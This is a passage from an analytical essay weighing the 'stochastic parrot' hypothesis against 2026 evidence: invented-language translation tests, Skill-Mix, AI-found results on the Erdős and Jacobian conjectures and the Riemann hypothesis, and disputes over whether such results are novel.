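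One group of tasks used letter pairs that are rare in English, such as "qw". A model might repeat these just because they were in the prompt. To check this, the researchers asked first for an ordinary English story, then for an English story with the rare pairs listed in the prompt, and then for a story in a new language built from those pairs. The table gives the median share of rare pairs among all letter pairs in the output.

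| Model | Ordinary story | Pairs listed, story in English | Story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3, reasoning off | 0% | 4.2% | 39.6% |
| OLMo 2 | 0% | 3.0% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3, reasoning on | 0.03% | 3.0% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3, pretrained only | 0% | 0% | 0.04% |

Qwen's last figure is low because its output included reasoning in English; without that reasoning, it was 62.9%. Showing the models the pairs had a small effect, and telling them to use the pairs had a large one, except in Llama 3.

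In another task, the models had to add an irrelevant verb, marked with the ending "-qw", next to every verb. When the instructions also required the added verb to be unrelated in meaning, all the models chose less closely related verbs. This departs from ordinary prose, in which neighboring words tend to share a topic.

The hardest tasks required translation between two invented systems, and here the researchers had an answer key. In one system, "-qw" marked the past tense, "-jx" the present and "-kz" the future. In the other, "-jx" marked the past, "-kz" the present and "-qw" the future. The translation had to change "-qw" to "-jx", and a model that copied the ending would turn the past into the future. There were about 15 such rules. A second translation task used numbers and punctuation marks, so the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. Qwen3 with reasoning occasionally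 matched an answer key exactly. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, its median score on the second task was 0.65, compared with 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0 for OLMo 2 and Llama 3.

Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight training collections for 19 distinctive strings from the tasks and found only one, which appeared in unrelated contexts. They also tested whether an n-gram model built from such collections could continue the translation prompts, and it almost never predicted a correct next token.

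The exact translations are good evidence against the strong hypothesis, since surface patterns would favor almost any other output. The other translation results are weaker, because many show only that a model's answer was closer to the answer key than a random string of characters. Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that the strong hypothesis fails even for a model that has only been pretrained, but the Llama 3 results give that conclusion little support. Llama 3 barely used the new language in the stories, and its answers to the harder translation task were no better than random strings by the main measure. The experiment refutes the hypothesis for some post-trained models, but the refutation is much less certain for language models in Bender and Koller's sense.

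### Combining skills

Another approach is to ask for combinations that are too numerous to have been written down. In *Skill-Mix* (2023), Dingli Yu, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues chose several language skills at random, such as metaphor, self-serving bias and the red herring, along with an uncommon topic such as sewing or dueling. A model then had to write a few sentences on the topic that displayed all the skills. With 100 skills and 100 topics, the number of tasks that combine five skills is

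$$\binom{100}{5} \times 100 \approx 7.5 \text{ billion}$$

The number of possible combinations alone doesn't prove that a given one is new, because the training data are also huge. Suppose each skill appears in one short passage in 100 and the topic in one in 10,000. If they occur independently, a combination of five skills with that topic appears in one passage in 10¹⁴. A collection of 10¹¹ passages would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing it. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills, and Yu and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was more than a stochastic parrot.

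The calculation depends on the assumption of independence, but self-serving excuses and red herrings, for example, probably occur together more often than chance would suggest. Another weakness is that language models graded most of the answers. A 2024 follow-up by Haoyu Zhao and colleagues provides better evidence because they controlled the extra training. They trained smaller models on texts that combined two or three skills, and the models got better at combining four or five. The models also got better at combining skills that the researchers had left out of this training. They had evidently learned something about combining skills in general, although they had already encountered every individual skill in pretraining.

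### An old conjecture and a short formula

Open problems in mathematics are a more demanding test, because no textbook contains the answer. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, as The Decoder reported that month. The problem is to place n points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 such pairs, but a square grid can give many more. In a large grid of points with whole-number coordinates, a typical point has 12 others at a distance of exactly 5, because 5² = 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid by a factor of five turns those distances into 1 and gives about 6n unit pairs.

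Larger grids allow distances with still more matches, so the number of pairs grows slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, meaning that the maximum is

$$n^{1 + o(1)}$$

where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks toward zero as n grows. To disprove this, one needs arrangements with at least n^(1+ε) pairs for some fixed ε above zero and for arbitrarily large n. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof that they exist.

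By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. This result is unusually easy to examine. The conjecture, which goes back to 1939, is about maps that move each point to a new one by means of polynomials. For example,

$$F(x, y) = (x + y^2,\; y)$$

sends the point (1, 2) to (5, 2). The map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks a tiny region around each point. Here it is

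$$\det \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2y \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = 1$$

everywhere, so the map never squashes a region flat. Another polynomial map, (x − y², y), undoes it. According to the conjecture, there is always a polynomial map that undoes the original if the determinant is a constant other than zero.

A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is a map whose determinant is constant but which sends two different points, possibly with complex coordinates, to the same place, so it has no inverse. Given the formulas and two such points, a reader can confirm the counterexample using only algebra, by multiplying out the determinant and substituting both points. Finding the formulas is much harder. Three cubic polynomials in three variables have 60 coefficients between them, so even if each coefficient can only be −1, 0 or 1, there are 3⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10²⁸, possible maps. Terence Tao noted in "A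 digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample" (July 2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

In this case, Fable produced a new set of formulas with a property that many mathematicians had believed impossible. It could not have copied them from a published source, because publishing them would have settled the conjecture. Repeating the surface patterns of earlier writing would also have favored the opposite conclusion, since decades of writing about the conjecture consist largely of attempts to prove it. The result is hard to reconcile with the strong hypothesis, but it doesn't show how Fable arrived at the formulas, or how much it relied on known techniques and on the person using it.

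### The primes

In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson announced this on his blog under the title "The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis". The original hypothesis implies that the number of primes up to n differs by at most about √n, apart from logarithmic factors, from what one would expect if each whole number x had a probability of 1/ln(x) of being prime (Aaronson, 2026).

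A month earlier, AI had proved a weaker version, in which certain complex numbers, the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, lie at most 3/8 from the line where the hypothesis places them. This limits the error to about

$$n^{1/2 + 3/8} = n^{7/8}$$

There are roughly 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴. The October result allowed an error of about 10²¹ in that count, while the full hypothesis allows only about 10¹².

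The proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. Its length makes it a poor case for judging what was new. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to extract and reconstruct its ideas. A reader of the post linked to an announcement suggesting that a human mathematician might have found a proof several months earlier, with about 2% as many pages. If so, the models could have copied it only if they had access to it.

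Aaronson meant the title ironically, but many people on social media missed the joke and were indignant that anyone could still call the models stochastic parrots after they had proved the Riemann hypothesis. That was Aaronson's point. The joke is an argument against the phrase as most people use it, but not against the claim about intent, because a proof can be correct whether or not anyone means to tell the reader something.

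In "Quantifying the mathocalypse" (December 2026), djbinder on LessWrong ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples, where trying many candidates pays off, made up only a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

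### Whose ideas were they?

A correct answer to an open problem can still be a small extension of someone else's work. In *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype*, Gebru and Bender (2026) argue that experts who examined that summer's mathematical results found them less novel than they first appeared. The essay came out in September, before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Work on the equations of fluid flow gives some support for this. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster describing work done "with a great deal of help from LLMs". Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a method for showing that a fluid's motion can break down under an irregular outside force. Buckmaster and a colleague extended it to smooth forces and to the Euler equations for incompressible fluids. Buckmaster credits Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the ideas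 that made this possible. In the same post, theHigherGeometer complains that OpenAI's work on a related problem didn't properly cite the people who had laid the basis for it.

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, made a broader complaint in an open letter. Pachter (2026) reports in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else* that they object to AI companies rushing to announce solutions, which leaves no time for "the isolation of new methods and ideas" or for citing earlier work. They are criticizing the companies, but the rush also makes the remix question harder to answer, because neither side can know how much of a proof is new until someone has separated its new steps from its borrowed ones.

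Biology has an even more difficult case. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted for editing genes. In CNN's "Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy" (October 2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He didn't allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times in September that it didn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team couldn't read them.

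If Anthropic is right, two groups found the same thing independently, as scientists often do. But an outsider can't confirm this by searching published text, because the earlier work was unpublished. The dispute is also about whether people may have supplied the direction, which would be neither copying nor independent discovery. Copying from published text is easier to rule out for most of the mathematical problems, because a published solution would have been widely known, but an unpublished hint is still possible.

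### Did the search do the work?

One can accept that the results are new and still deny that the language model deserves credit for them. Thore Graepel, who helped create the Go program AlphaGo, argues this way in an October 2026 essay, "Don't be fooled—LLMs don't reason". The Chinese technology outlet Jiqizhixin (2026) describes the essay's central example, AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Commentators at first suspected that the move was a bug.

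AlphaGo's neural network, trained on human games to predict what an expert would play, gave this move a probability of about one in 10,000. A separate search procedure explored possible continuations and found that the move led to a better position than more natural moves did. Graepel therefore credits the search with the discovery. He likens a language model to the network, and argues that letting it write out intermediate steps only runs the same prediction process for longer. He also objects that the model's knowledge isn't separate from its reasoning, that it keeps no explicit record of which beliefs it has revised, and that its stated reasons are often invented afterward.

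David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, replied that these objections apply to him too. Graepel answered that people reason well only with help, such as pencil and paper or the scientific method. Duvenaud then pointed out that a language model could have similar tools. Graepel's remaining claim is about what a model needs to reason reliably, which is different from the claim that it can only recombine text.

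Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, raises a related doubt about the hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October. He complains that the company didn't disclose its procedure, so readers can't tell whether the model wrote each proof in one go or repeatedly revised it after feedback from Lean. The results could be a step toward general intelligence, or a clever use of Lean and artificial training data that works only where a program can check the answers.

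This is a strong objection to drawing conclusions about medicine or history from success in mathematics. It is weaker as an explanation of that success. A proof checker can reject a bad proof but doesn't suggest a good one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N independent attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

If a model has a one in 1,000 chance of producing a correct proof on each attempt, a thousand attempts will produce at least one 63% of the time, so a checker that picks out correct proofs can make an unreliable model productive. But if the model had only a table of common word sequences, its chance of producing a long proof of a new theorem might be 10⁻⁴⁰ per attempt. Even a billion billion attempts would then have only about one chance in 10²² of success. The model has to make the right steps fairly likely before a checker can help. AlphaGo's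 search similarly depended on its neural network to narrow down an astronomical number of possible games.

Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026), in "New Math from OpenAI", reports that OpenAI's model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. Retraction Watch (October 2026), in "OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...", reports that it solved or made progress on 372, a little over 9%. These figures make blind trial and error an unlikely explanation, but they leave Marcus's question about revision open, because one prompt can start a long process. The filter still matters. By Aaronson's account in November, researchers had withdrawn several AI results without a Lean certificate but none with one.

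Defenders of the remix view have to concede more when models are trained with rewards. When developers reward a model for solutions that a program has checked, the model learns partly from its own solutions and the results of the checks, not from anything a person wrote. AlphaGo had also improved by playing against itself. If "training text" includes the model's own solutions, the model may be recombining them, but they could already contain something that was in no human source. This argument doesn't apply to language models as the 2021 paper defines them.

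### What would a remix leave out?

Bender describes a model's output as a "remix" of its training data. She offers this as a description rather than a hypothesis to test, and it is easy to defend because a model's words come from its training data and a remix can be new. But the description would also fit a model's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and calling the proof a remix would give no reason to value it less.

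The claim that language models only remix their training text rules something out only if it specifies what the pieces are. If the pieces are words or symbols, any text counts as a remix. All of mathematics would too, since every proof in Lean, whether written by a person or a machine, applies a few basic rules repeatedly to axioms and earlier results. If the pieces are phrases of some minimum length, the claim is testable, and the translations Qwen3 wrote using only numbers and punctuation are evidence against it.

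A more interesting version of the claim treats known methods as the pieces being recombined. It would rule out any result whose main idea isn't a close variant of something in the literature. Buckmaster's account fits this version, because the central ideas came from other people. So do the slope questions that Ruis and colleagues traced to explanations and code. The Jacobian counterexample may be an exception, but specialists would have to compare its construction with earlier ones to confirm this. The same test should apply to people, who also build on known methods. Acknowledging where his own contribution started wouldn't make Buckmaster's work parroting.

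One could instead argue that models can help prove results but have shown little ability to build theories. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026), a mathematician at Université Paris Cité, describes using models to find references, suggest approaches and prove things. He is happy for a model to supply the key idea of a proof, but he hasn't seen much evidence that models can sustain theory-building or decide which results should organize a paper. When Graepel asked one of his critics whether language models had produced a powerful new scientific theory, the critic conceded that they hadn't yet.

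That claim is based on a few people's experience, and Idrissi presents his part of it that way. It would be false if a model originated a concept or theory that other mathematicians adopted because it helped them with their own problems. It is also narrower than the strong parrot hypothesis, which would have excluded the theorems as well.
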